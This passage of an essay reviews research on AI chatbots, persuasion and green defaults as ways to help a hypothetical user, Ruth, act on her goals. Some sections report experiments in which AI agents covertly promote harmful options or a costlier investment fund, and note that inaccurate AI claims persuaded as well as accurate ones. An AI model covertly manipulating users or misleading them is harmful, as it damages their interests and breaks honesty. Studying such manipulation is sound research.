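An assistant might begin helping someone eat less meat by turning that goal into a plan. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* compared five chatbots that tried to do this for 543 people, whose goals ranged from running a marathon to learning Python. The simplest chatbot asked two fixed questions. Another used a script to lead people through the process step by step. The other three added AI to the script: one offered examples suited to each person, one pointed out what was missing from people's answers, and one did both.

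The script and the feedback helped people write better goals and if-then plans, but the examples made no difference to the main results. None of these made people more committed to their goals or more inclined to act on their plans, and the researchers didn't measure what people did afterwards. A good plan might still help later by reminding Ruth of the soup in the freezer, even on an evening when she feels no more committed than before.

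Conversation can raise people's intentions, at least for a short time. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (Bak, Quan and colleagues, 2025) describes a dietary counselor built on the small, 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, Meta's open model. It used motivational interviewing, in which a counselor asks open questions and reflects the answers back so that clients come up with their own reasons to change. The two dozen or so participants expected to improve their diets within six months but had no plans to start within the next 30 days, which is roughly Ruth's position.

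Each person spent about ten minutes with the counselor and ten with an ordinary version of the same model. Before and after each conversation, they rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to change their diet immediately. Their ratings rose after both conversations, but much more after the one with the counselor. Their knowledge of healthy eating and their views of its benefits hardly changed. In the last third of the counselor's conversations, participants made 19 statements committing themselves to change, and nobody argued for staying the same.

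Bak and colleagues didn't check what participants ate afterward, and the participants knew that the study was about changing diets, so some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. One participant recalled the counselor asking how a sugar addiction fitted the kind of person they wanted to be. They said the question was uncomfortable but made them take the problem more seriously. Ruth's chatbot asks a similar question in version C, but this participant had signed up for the conversation and wasn't asked at eleven at night.

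In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured behavior over four weeks. Their app encourages exercise with weekly plans, activity tracking, reminders and a picture of a garden that grows with the user's progress. They randomly gave 54 people either the full app, which includes an AI coach, or a version without AI. People who had the coach came to believe more strongly that their activity was good for them, enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal.

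People with the coach didn't clearly exercise more than the others, though. In both groups, activity rose and the number of people getting the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. The study was too small to rule out a useful difference. Jörke and colleagues suggest that a better attitude may help people keep exercising in the long run, but four weeks is too short to tell. People with the coach also spent more than five times as long in the app, but that doesn't show it was helping them, just as time spent on social media feeds doesn't show that the feeds help people.

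### A year with an automated coach

Nestoras Mathioudakis says in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) that very few randomized trials, even outside diabetes prevention, have compared AI programs for patients directly with standard human care. *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* reviewed 11 studies and found only one randomized trial, the one Mathioudakis led.

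Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, referred 368 American adults to one of two year-long programs. All were overweight and had prediabetes (blood sugar that is high but below the level for diabetes). Half got remote human coaches, and the other half got an app called Sweetch and a digital scale, with no human coaching.

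Participants succeeded if they kept their blood sugar below the diabetic level and either lost 5 percent of their weight, lost 4 percent while exercising for 150 minutes a week, or lowered their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, by 0.2 percentage points. In the app group 31.7 percent succeeded, compared with 31.9 percent in the group with human coaches. More people began the program in the app group, 93.4 percent compared with 82.7 percent in the coached group.

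The Sweetch trial had no group without a program, so it can't show how many people would have succeeded on their own. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes a six-month trial that compared usual care with Alive-PD, an automated program that set weekly diet and exercise goals and sent tailored emails. HbA1c fell by 0.26 percentage points with the program and by 0.18 with usual care. So the program helped, but the fall with usual care was about two-thirds as large. It was also close to the 0.2-point fall that could count as success in the Sweetch trial. The two trials had different patients, but this suggests that the app made little difference for some of the 31.7 percent.

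It's also unclear whether the AI was the part of Sweetch that helped. The app sent notifications based on the user's location, movements and calendar, and learned from her responses which ones to send, which makes them hypernudges in Mills's sense. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) asked 128 Sweetch users at the end of the year what had helped them reach their goals. Only 29 percent agreed that the notifications had helped, while half credited the scale and close to half credited the tracking of weight or activity.

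People don't always know what influenced them, so the notifications may have done more than users thought. But Bloom's results fit the users' view, since people who had tracking and plans without an AI coach improved about as much as people who also had the coach. If most of the improvement comes from tracking, that is ethically reassuring. People who use a scale learn something true about themselves and decide what to do about it, so it's hard to call the scale manipulative on any theory.

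Use of Sweetch declined over the year, and the typical user opened it on only 98 days. Those who used it most were more likely to succeed, but Lalani and colleagues caution that they may have been more motivated to begin with, or kept using it because they were losing weight. The trial began in 2021, before modern chatbots. A current model might coach better, but nobody has yet shown this in a trial of the same length.

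### Getting people to act once

AI has a much clearer effect on what people do in the next few minutes. For *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. They told AI models to persuade people to sign a real petition without revealing this goal, in conversations that lasted about seven minutes. The petitions were about issues such as nuclear war, electoral reform and the treatment of pigs. To sign, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates.

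In the first experiment, people who had talked to a persuading AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. In the second, which used some newer models and different instructions, the difference was 19.7 points. Both figures are far above the 1.4 points that nudge units achieve on average. But the participants were paid, and most people wouldn't spend seven minutes talking to a stranger's chatbot.

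The effects looked smaller when acting took more money or effort. In the first experiment, the conversation raised donations to the organization behind the petition by about 8 pence. Participants could also earn money for the organization by clicking on the screen up to 100 times. The conversation added 2.3 clicks on average, but this effect depended largely on one petition about child poverty. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues say that nobody knows whether the results would extend to harder actions, such as dieting.

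How much the AI changed people's opinions had little to do with how much it got them to act. Across the 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type in the first experiment, increases in support for a petition were almost unrelated to increases in signatures (the correlation was 0.05). Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Studies that measure only opinions, including those on chatbots that argue for policies, may therefore be a poor guide to what AI can make people do.

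The most effective strategy, which let the AI combine all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would sign came second, at 21.2 points, ahead of arousing their outrage or having them imagine regretting doing nothing. This suggests that Ruth's assistant could avoid using guilt with little or no loss of effectiveness. The same kind of planning didn't make people keener to act in the goal-setting experiment, but there they were planning for a later day, while here the petition came straight after the conversation.

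The AI increased signatures mainly among people who had already supported the petition, while it changed opinions mainly among those who hadn't. So when it got people to sign, it was mostly helping them act on a view they already held, which is close to what Ruth wants from her assistant. But people can support a petition without wanting help to sign it, and nobody in the experiment had asked for help.

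### Donations and how long the effect lasts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with professional fundraisers. They hired 18 canvassers, who earned £140 an hour, from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. The canvassers and Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 each held text conversations with participants, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

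Compared with people who chatted about something else, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers might do better in person. In related experiments on political opinions, the AI lost its advantage over coached champion debaters when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and short messages. Its advantage seems to have come largely from making more factual claims. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell which of their partners had made things up.

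About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another chance to donate and detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers. Opinions also mostly returned to where they had been. The AI had shifted them by 12.9 points immediately after a conversation of about 15 minutes, and 1.9 points remained after a median of ten months. The remaining shift is not trivial for such a short conversation, but it doesn't amount to a change of habits.

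### An AI with a hidden aim

The AI in the donation experiment worked for a good cause, but in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave some AI agents harmful aims. The 233 participants considered imaginary decisions about either purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product the person didn't need or a habit of blaming oneself. People rated the options before and after talking to one of three AI agents. One tried to help them, another secretly promoted a harmful option, and the third did the same with a list of psychological tactics to draw on.

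In the financial decisions, people switched to a harmful option in about 60 percent of cases after talking to either of the manipulative agents. With the helpful agent, the share was 28.3 percent according to the paper's results section and 35.8 percent according to its abstract. In the personal decisions, the shares were about 42 percent with the manipulative agents and 13 percent with the helpful one. Giving the AI a list of tactics, rather than only telling it what to promote, made no difference to how many people switched, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to get results like these.

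At least three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative agent still found it helpful. The choices were imaginary, however, and people may take less care when their choices have no consequences. The number who switched to a harmful option even with the helpful agent suggests that some scenarios were confusing or that people's initial preferences were weak.

### One chatbot and two funds

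Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used real money and a choice with a right answer. Participants had an income of 100 units in each of six periods. They first decided how much to invest each period, and the rest went into savings. Then they chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary stock index and differed only in their fees. Fund A charged 2 units for each purchase and took 9 percent of the final value, while Fund B charged 6 units for each purchase and took 3 percent of the final value.

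For someone who invests x units each time, the final values are:

Fund A: (x − 2) × 0.91 × growth

Fund B: (x − 6) × 0.97 × growth

Growth depends on the index and is the same for both funds. So Fund A is better when

0.91x − 1.82 > 0.97x − 5.82, which means x < 66.7

A participant who invested 45 units should choose Fund A, and one who invested all 100 should choose Fund B, regardless of how the index performs or how they feel about risk. Rizzo and Whitman's objection that an outsider can't tell a mistake from a preference has little force here, because nobody who wants more money has a reason to choose the worse fund.

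Some participants chose without advice, while others first talked to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. When the researchers asked this model which fund was better, without telling it to favor either, it answered correctly 99 percent of the time. In the experiment, they told it to promote a randomly chosen fund, so it argued for the worse one about half the time. Participants didn't know about these instructions.

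In another version, participants learned that their bank provided the chatbot and that another participant, playing the bank, would get a bonus depending on their choice. They didn't learn which choice would earn it. The remaining participants got advice from humans, who received £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting. Most of these advisers were ordinary members of the public, but a smaller group said they worked as financial advisers.

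| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Member of the public | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7 percent of people chose the better fund. The chatbot raised that share by more than 20 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by almost 30 when it promoted the other one. It influenced people more than the amateur advisers did in both directions. It also influenced them slightly more than the professionals did, but there were too few professionals for a firm comparison.

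Learning about the bank's interest made no significant difference. This fits the bookstore experiment, where "Sponsored" labels did little to protect shoppers. Participants couldn't tell from the warning whether the bank's interest went against their own, so they may not have known how to respond.

It is unclear whether financial knowledge protects people from a chatbot's bad advice. People who invested at least 67 units tended to score higher on financial literacy, and 87.7 percent of them chose the better fund without advice, but fewer than half did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suspect that many in this group had simply picked the fund with the lower management fee, which happened to be right for them. If so, they were relying on a rule of thumb that the chatbot could easily argue them out of, and real experts might be harder to persuade.

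People who invested less most needed help, and they gained the most from good advice. Only 28.1 percent of them found the better fund on their own, compared with at least 74 percent when a chatbot promoted it. Sunstein hopes choice engines will bring this kind of benefit.

One weakness of the experiment is that participants had little money at stake. Under the researchers' payment formula, someone who invested everything and picked the worse fund would lose only about 6 pence on average, so it may be reasonable to take the chatbot's word instead of working through the fees. People might check more carefully if their pension depended on it, though real fees are also harder to compare.

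### Why it matters who sets the aim

The chatbot in the fund experiment was equally capable whichever fund it promoted. The harm came from its instructions, so a more capable model wouldn't necessarily have been safer. It might have been better at both finding the right fund and persuading people not to choose it.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on those instructions. Suppose the chatbot promotes the better fund with probability r. The share of people who choose well is then

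0.872r + 0.344(1 − r)

This equals the 63.7 percent who choose well without advice when r is about 0.55, so people would be better off with the chatbot, on average, as long as it promoted the right fund more than about 55 percent of the time. An honest adviser as accurate as GPT-5 mini would easily exceed that. A bank that always promoted its most expensive fund might not, and its customers couldn't easily find out. People were only a little less satisfied with bad advice than with good (3.75 compared with 4.08 on a five-point scale).

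We therefore need to know who chose the goal before we can count an assistant's persuasive power as a reason for or against letting it steer Ruth. Even if she chose the goal herself, an assistant she asks to help her save could recommend a fund, and whoever wrote its instructions could decide which one.

### One decision and a lasting habit

Getting someone to do something once is different from closing the gap between what she says she wants to do and what she does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth eats beef on 16 evenings a month and wants to cut this to 8. A conversation that made her 20 percentage points less likely to eat beef that evening, with no effect afterward, would prevent 0.2 beef dinners on average, or one-fortieth of the reduction she wants. If the chatbot had the same conversation with her every evening, and it kept working equally well, it would prevent six beef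 dinners a month. That is still two short of her goal, and it would take 30 conversations a month.

When an effect fades this quickly, a company also has a reason to keep contacting Ruth, which brings back the burdens that Mills associates with hypernudges. An assistant that helped her build a habit could gradually stop contacting her.

To show that AI had closed a gap like hers, researchers would need to record people's goals before steering began, follow them and a similar unassisted group for months, and check what happened after the assistant stopped. The Sweetch trial comes closest, because it followed people for a year and its participants had volunteered for a program to improve their health. But it had no untreated group, and it compared two programs without testing whether either had a lasting effect.

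Some decisions have lasting effects even though people make them only once. If a short conversation persuaded Ruth to raise her retirement contribution, the money would keep leaving her paycheck until she changed the setting. AI persuasion could probably do the most to close the gap between people's goals and their actions in decisions like this, because the result can last even after the conversation's effect fades. Bad decisions can last in the same way. If a chatbot talked her into an expensive fund just once, she might pay the higher fees for thirty years.

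## Green defaults and nudges toward moral ideals

Saving more for retirement would mostly benefit Ruth, while eating less meat for the climate's sake would mostly benefit other people. That makes eating less meat a professed moral ideal, like buying green power or giving to charity. Thaler and Sunstein test a nudge by whether it leaves the chooser better off by her own judgment. This test is of limited use for moral ideals, because a meat-free default could be worth having even if it made Ruth's dinners slightly worse.

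Defenders of such a default can justify it in three ways:

- It helps people live by their ideals. This covers Ruth, who said she wants to eat less meat, but not her neighbor who loves beef.
- It prevents harm to others. This covers the neighbor too, since his beef does as much damage as hers. But then it's harder to explain why he may opt out, because laws against harming others don't usually let people opt out.
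- It serves a public target, such as Switzerland's commitment to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to zero by 2050. This depends on how the public chose the target and on whether steering households is a fair way to meet it.

In the earlier grocery app example, 60 of 100 users gained 10 points each from a meat-free default and the other 40 lost 30 each, for a total of −600. Suppose each user's switch also spares other people 8 points of climate damage. The total becomes

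800 − 600 = +200

but the 40 users are just as badly off as before. The default may still be right. However, the company should then admit that it wants those users to give something up for others, and not claim that it is helping them.

### How well green power defaults stick

*Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs* (Ebeling and Lotz, 2015) reports a randomized trial with German electricity customers. About 7 percent bought green power when they had to select it, compared with about 70 percent when it was already selected and they could opt out, according to Stanford University's *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*. The researchers had expected the default only to double sales. However, Germany often subsidized green power, so customers who kept it may have given up little.

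Ulf Liebe, Jennifer Gewinner and Andreas Diekmann studied two Swiss suppliers with about 234,000 households and 9,000 businesses between them. Both suppliers moved customers who did not opt out to a slightly more expensive renewable tariff. The University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* (2021) gives the share of customers on conventional power before and after the change.

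| Customers | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier A, households | 97% | 15% |
| Supplier A, businesses | 97% | 23% |
| Supplier B, households | 98.8% | 11% |
| Supplier B, businesses | 99.3% | 15.3% |

In the sixth year, 80 percent of supplier A's households and 71 percent of its businesses were still on the green tariff. These customers weren't randomly assigned, but such a large and sudden change leaves little doubt that the default caused it. Gewinner (2019), in *Default Rules as a Soft Incentive in Promoting Renewable Energy Uptake*, also found that a green default influenced households more than businesses. This may be because businesses have larger bills and someone whose job is to check them.

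### What staying with a default reveals

Households that keep green power may approve of it, or they may never have looked at their contract. Ghesla, Grieder and Schubert tried to find out which in *Nudging the Poor and the Rich* (2019). In 2013, a utility in a Swiss city had introduced five contracts, from cheap and less green to expensive and very green, and made the middle one the default. Four years later, the researchers asked customers to choose from the same five with nothing preselected, then compared 1,362 people's answers with the contracts they held.

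Of the 892 people on the default contract, only 31 percent chose it in the survey. Another 42 percent wanted a cheaper contract, and 28 percent wanted a greener one. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that most of these customers stayed with the default without endorsing it.

People were less likely to have left the default if they had put off the decision, found it complicated, or taken the default as a recommendation. All respondents also rated how well various reasons described them, on a scale from 1 to 4. Keeping the effort low averaged 2.7 and seeing the default as a recommendation 2.5, compared with 1.6 for never getting around to a decision and 1.4 for forgetting. This suggests that trust in the utility mattered as well as inertia, though some people may not like to admit forgetting. *Do green defaults reduce meat consumption?*, a review of meal defaults, also suggests that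 these defaults work mainly through implied endorsement and the effort of choosing something else.

Sebastian Lotz has another explanation for the German result. Stanford University reports that he thinks actively saying no to a good cause clashes with people's image of themselves as green. A default may also make people attached to the option they were given. *Enhanced “Green Nudging”* cites a study in which people wanted more money to give up default green power than they would have paid to get it.

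If a green default is meant to prevent harm, customers' reasons for staying on it hardly matter as long as emissions fall. But a utility that claims to help customers live by their ideals needs to know that they hold those ideals, and a low opt-out rate doesn't show that they do.

### Whether people with green values respond differently

Using a large German household survey, Kaiser, Bernauer and colleagues found in *The power of green defaults* that people tend to keep green defaults, especially if they are concerned about climate change. In the Swiss city, people who cared more about nature were more likely to want a greener contract than the default. But after Ghesla and colleagues controlled for other differences, these people were no more likely to have left the default. People who wanted a greener contract were also more likely than others to say that the choice had been complicated.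 A moderately green default can therefore keep people with strong ideals from choosing a greener contract.

Meal defaults may do little for people who already want to change. *Changing the default meal option at university events* (Zhang, Wharton and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Hielkema and colleagues in which a vegetarian default worked on people who weren't trying to eat less meat but had no significant effect on people who were. Perhaps many of those trying to cut down would have picked the vegetarian dish anyway. The result differs from the broader finding that nudges work best when people already want the option.

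If Hielkema's result is typical, it creates a problem for Ruth's grocery app. A meat-free default is best justified for users who say they want one, but it may change their behavior least. It would mostly change what other users buy, and the app could justify that only with the argument about harm to others. Ruth may be an exception, because she still buys as much beef as before.

Asking people to make a pledge before nudging them has had mixed results. *Designing plant-based defaults to maximize uptake while minimizing reactance* (2026) describes a large online experiment on meal orders in which a green default worked best when people pledged first. In another experiment it cites, nudging people who had just pledged to eat sustainably briefly backfired among those who were already motivated. They may have resented being nudged after making their own decision.

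### Who pays for the green default

In the Swiss city, poorer households on the default were the most likely to want something cheaper.

| Monthly household income | Wanted a cheaper contract | Wanted the default | Wanted a greener contract |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 6,000 francs | 50% | 25% | 26% |
| 6,001 to 10,000 francs | 41% | 33% | 26% |
| Above 10,000 francs | 34% | 34% | 32% |

Poorer people also tended to know less about the contracts, and more of them saw the default as a recommendation. Ghesla and colleagues compare the default to "a hidden tax on the poor". It cost only one Swiss cent per kilowatt-hour more than the cheapest contract, so a household using 4,000 kilowatt-hours a year (an invented figure) would pay 40 francs extra, or about $40. But the researchers roughly estimate that cutting emissions through the default cost consumers more than the damage those emissions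 would have caused, by some estimates of that damage.

*Subjective energy poverty and attitudes on climate change mitigation measures* (Sivonen, Siipi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a green default can hurt people who are short of money. Some know they can't afford it and opt out, but may feel inadequate for doing so. Others don't realize they can't afford it, so they keep paying for it. In Finland in 2021, 18 percent of households spent more than a tenth of their disposable income on energy, and 27 percent called energy costs a regular burden, but only 8 percent were in both groups. So 10 percent spent that much without calling it a regular burden, and some of them might not think to opt out.

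Sivonen and colleagues don't estimate how common these harms are. They suggest subsidizing green power, making it clearer how to opt out, or using the default mainly in better-off areas. An AI assistant that knew Ruth's bills could judge what she can afford better than it could from her zip code, but she would have to let it look at her finances.

### Diners who go elsewhere

Zhang and colleagues randomly gave 360 people invited to six American university events one of two sign-up forms. One preselected a meal with meat, and the other a plant-based meal. The plant-based default made people 43 percentage points more likely to choose the plant-based meal. People chose in advance, when they couldn't see or smell the food, which may have helped the default work.

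In a cafeteria, people can also avoid the default by eating somewhere else. Faunalytics' *Plant-Based Defaults Boost Sustainability In University Dining* describes a five-week randomized trial at three American universities. On some days, serving stations displayed only the plant-based dish, with a sign saying that meat was available on request. The plant-based share of dishes rose from 27 to 58 percent, but the stations served 26 percent fewer dishes.

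For every 100 dishes the stations served on an ordinary day, 73 contained meat. On a default day they would serve 74 dishes, about 31 of them with meat, a fall of 57 percent in meat dishes. If the students who account for the 26 missing dishes all ate meat elsewhere, the total would be 57 meat dishes, a fall of only 22 percent. The actual fall is probably between these two figures, so the default seems to have reduced meat dishes even if many students avoided it by eating elsewhere.

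Other canteens have removed meat for a day. *No need for meat as most customers do not leave canteens* reports that on monthly meat-free days at German university canteens, up to 22 percent of customers at one site went to nearby places that served meat. Swiss electricity customers could not go elsewhere, because each household had to buy from its local supplier.

Some meal defaults keep working for months. *Reducing meat consumption through default nudging* (2025) followed a Dutch university cafeteria that displayed only vegetarian food and served meat on request. Sales of meat items over two weeks fell from 604 to 168 just after the change and to 78 ten weeks later. The study had no comparison cafeteria and didn't measure what people ate at home. The kitchen also began offering fewer meat items. The cafeteria went fully vegetarian after learning of the results, so anyone who had accepted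 the default because they could still order meat then had reason to object.

A default also has to be easy to accept. *Effect of a portion-size default nudge on meat consumption and diner satisfaction* describes tests at Stanford University in which staff served meat with smaller spoons. A spoon 25 percent smaller than usual reduced the amount served by 18 percent, though this could have been due to chance. A spoon half the usual size did not reduce the amount served and left diners less satisfied.

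*Nudging meat off the plate in foodservice* (Schäufele-Elbers, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 field experiments and found that defaults cut meat consumption by 54 percent on average. But only 12 of the 78 nudges it analyzed were defaults, according to Faunalytics' *Changing The Default Choice Should Be The Default Nudge*.

The essay *Scaled up, I expect defaults to reduce meat consumption by ~1-2 pp* predicts that meal defaults would reduce meat consumption by only 1 or 2 percentage points if ordinary institutions adopted them. It argues that many studies measure a single meal, that staff may not follow the plan when no researcher is watching, and that people care enough about meat to seek it out. At one of the three American universities, for example, staff apparently told students they could have meat and sometimes steered them toward it. The forecast is a guess, but a 43-point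 effect at a catered event is a poor guide to what people eat over a year.

### Moral licensing and donations

Someone who has lentils for lunch might have steak for dinner to make up for the missing meat, or feel that the lentils entitle her to take an extra flight. The second response is moral licensing, in which a person uses one good act to excuse a later lapse. It could cancel some of the benefit of a green default.

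Moral licensing could have led the Swiss suppliers' customers to use more power once it was clean, but six years of consumption data showed no sign of this, according to the University of Warwick. The study couldn't rule out that customers lapsed in other ways, such as by driving more. A default may also be less likely than a deliberate choice to cause licensing, because people who haven't noticed it have no good deed to feel proud of. If so, telling Ruth about her green default could make licensing slightly more likely, but that would be a poor reason to hide the default from her.

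Defaults may have less effect on donations. In the experiment by Schütze and colleagues, preselecting a gift of €10 had no clear effect on the average donation. People notice giving away €10 more readily than paying an extra cent per kilowatt-hour. Conversations with an AI have raised donations more clearly, but these conversations rely on persuasion rather than inertia.

### Green defaults in an AI shopping agent

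An AI agent that does Ruth's shopping could apply a green default to everything she buys. Research on pre-filled shopping carts suggests this could change her diet. *Public acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices* cites an experiment that started low-income American shoppers with a nutritionally balanced online cart. Over five weeks, they bought food with fewer calories than a control group did. That default promoted health, but a cart could also start with low-emission food.

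Ruth would normally look at a cart before paying, but an agent might order without showing it to her. The agents in *Preference Is Not Permission* bought things their users were supposed to dislike. Ruth could give hers a narrower instruction, such as "Choose the lower-emission product if it adds no more than $5 a week to my bill." She would then have decided how much extra to spend on her ideal, and the agent would only have to find the products.

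An agent could also check for rebound effects, which a cafeteria can't do. If Ruth bought less beef for weekdays but twice as much for weekends, the agent would see it in her orders. But an unwanted default that followed her from store to store would be harder to avoid than a cafeteria counter.

### Ideals that are partly for show

Some people who praise green power may just want others to think well of them, or want to think well of themselves. Rizzo and Whitman warn that people give up almost nothing by stating a goal. This warning is especially relevant to moral ideals, because stating them can earn admiration.

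The Swiss survey contains some evidence of this. Of the 325 people who had switched to a cheaper, less green contract than the default, 39 percent made a hypothetical choice that was greener than their actual contract. Of the 145 who had switched to a greener contract than the default, 23 percent made a hypothetical choice that was less green than their actual contract. Overall, people's answers leaned somewhat greener than their contracts, even though the survey had warned them about the difference between hypothetical and real choices. Some may have changed their minds since choosing their contract.

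However, someone who buys the cheaper product may still sincerely hold the ideal. Ruth can care about the climate and find lentils a nuisance on a Friday. *Beyond Standard Defaults* notes that consumers often value the environment but also weigh higher prices, inconvenience and doubts about how well a green product will work.

An assistant can reduce the risk of acting on an ideal the user wouldn't make sacrifices for by asking about the sacrifice as well as the ideal. If it asks only "Do you care about the climate?", the user may say yes to look good. The user is less likely to do that if the assistant asks "Green power would cost you about $40 more a year. Do you want it?", especially if it will act on a yes.

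### Whether a default takes the merit out of a good act

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because it's good for business. Kant thought this was right but had no moral worth, because the shopkeeper didn't do it out of duty. Ruth seems to deserve even less moral credit if she eats lentils only because they were already in her basket. By this reasoning, a city could meet its climate target through defaults without any of its residents doing anything admirable.

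One reply is that moral worth isn't the point of a climate policy. A farmer whose fields flood less often benefits just as much if people cut their emissions through inertia. This reply is convincing if the default is meant to prevent harm or meet a public target.

It is less convincing as a defense of helping Ruth live by her ideals, because whether a default does that depends on the ideal. A default she never notices can help if she wants her emissions to fall, but not if she wants to be someone who makes sacrifices for the climate.

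In version A, Ruth sets the default herself and can deserve credit for doing so. She acted on her concern for the climate when she changed the setting, and she doesn't need to repeat the effort at every meal. Similarly, a person who sets up a monthly donation doesn't become less generous in the months when she forgets about it. In version B, the default is silent, so Ruth makes no such choice at the start, though she might earn some credit later if she notices the default and decides to keep it.

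Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just things, so a default might also help Ruth develop a habit she later values for its own sake. That seems more plausible for cooking lentils, which she has to do herself, than for green power, which she uses the same way as any other electricity.

### Asking people to choose

A company could ask people which contract they want instead of setting a default. If everyone in the Swiss survey had held the contract they picked there, 53 percent would have had the default or something greener, compared with the 76 percent who actually did. But 28 percent would have had something greener than the default, compared with the 11 percent who did. So the default put many more people on at least a moderately green contract, but asking would have put more people on contracts greener than the default.

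Asking people is better if the purpose is to help them live by their ideals, because those who want to do more can say so and those who would rather save money are left out. There is a stronger case for the default if the purpose is to prevent harm or meet a public target, and Ghesla and colleagues calculate that it did reduce emissions. But defending the default on those grounds also requires comparing it with taxes and subsidies, which can reduce harm without depending on some people not reading a letter.

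Asking also works only if people answer. Just 16 percent of the households that received the Swiss survey returned it, even though respondents were entered in a prize draw. A utility asking all its customers about their real contracts would probably get a higher response rate, but it would still need a default for those who didn't reply. Ruth's assistant is in a better position because it can ask her about green power the next time they talk.

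## Whether public approval of nudges counts as consent

A utility that can't get an answer from every customer might point to opinion surveys instead. In most countries surveyed, most people approve of green power defaults and many nudges toward healthier food. If approval counted as consent, governments and companies could say that the people they steer had already agreed.

### What people approve of

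For *Do Europeans like nudges?* (2016), Reisch and Sunstein described 15 policies to 7,079 people in six European countries in September 2015. They asked, "Do you approve or disapprove of the following hypothetical policy?" and allowed only those two answers. The table gives the percentage who approved of each of seven of these policies. The American figures come from an earlier survey, which the paper includes for comparison.

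| The government requires... | Italy | UK | France | Germany | Hungary | Denmark | US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calorie labels in chain restaurants | 86 | 85 | 85 | 84 | 74 | 63 | 87 |
| Healthy food in prominent places in large grocery stores | 78 | 74 | 85 | 63 | 59 | 48 | 56 |
| A green power default, with an opt-out | 74 | 65 | 57 | 67 | 65 | 55 | 67 |
| One meat-free day a week in public canteens | 72 | 52 | 62 | 55 | 46 | 30 | not asked |
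| Subliminal advertisements in movie theaters against smoking and overeating | 54 | 49 | 40 | 42 | 37 | 25 | 41 |
| A carbon charge of about €10 on air tickets, with an opt-out | 40 | 46 | 34 | 43 | 18 | 35 | 36 |
| A €50 gift to the Red Cross on tax returns, with an opt-out | 48 | 25 | 29 | 23 | 37 | 14 | 27 |

(The meat-free day isn't a nudge, because diners can't opt out.)

Reisch and Sunstein think that people mostly judge a nudge by its aim, but also believe that nobody should take their money without their clear agreement, even for a good cause. This makes the support for green power harder to interpret, because the question didn't mention a price. The Swiss default cost customers slightly more than the cheapest contract. Some people who approved of a green default might have objected if they had known it would raise their bills.

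Most Italians in the survey approved of subliminal advertising, the standard example of manipulation. This is a problem for anyone who treats approval as consent, because the message is still hidden from the person watching the film even if most people approve of the practice.

### Trust and habits

Sunstein, Reisch and Kaiser (2019), in *Trusting Nudges?*, asked people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, South Korea and the United States whether they approved of the same 15 policies. They also asked how much people trusted ten public institutions, including the police, the courts and parliament. They estimated that an otherwise average person with the lowest possible trust score had a 55 percent chance of approving of the government encouraging green power defaults, compared with almost 95 percent for someone with the highest score. The gap was smaller for most other policies. Across all 15, their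 figures imply a difference of about 20 percentage points between the least and most trusting people.

Approval of a nudge is partly approval of whoever is behind it. People's trust in their courts doesn't extend to a grocery company. People also approve of nudges for reasons other than trust. An earlier study of 14 countries by Sunstein, Reisch and Rauber found overwhelming support in South Korea and China, and Sunstein and colleagues note that government monitoring of the internet is one possible explanation for the Chinese answers. If people approve because they are afraid to object, their approval doesn't count as consent.

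Approval also varies with people's own habits. Sunstein and colleagues found that people who ate meat more often were less likely to approve of a meat-free day, and that smokers were less likely to approve of campaigns against smoking. Some smokers probably welcome the help, but on average people seem to prefer nudges against habits they don't have.

A majority can approve of a nudge that most of the people it affects would reject. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 people rarely eat meat, and 50 of them approve of a meat-free default. The other 40 eat meat often, and only 10 of them approve. Overall approval is 60 percent, but three-quarters of the frequent meat eaters, whose dinners would change most, are against it.

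### Open and hidden influence

Felsen, Castelo and Reiner, in *Decisional enhancement and autonomy*, asked 2,775 Americans and Canadians to imagine choosing between two companies, one of which had a program to improve people's decisions. For example, some people read about an employer whose cafeteria displayed the nutritional content of all its food, while others read about one that had made candy and chips harder to reach. Each person saw only one version.

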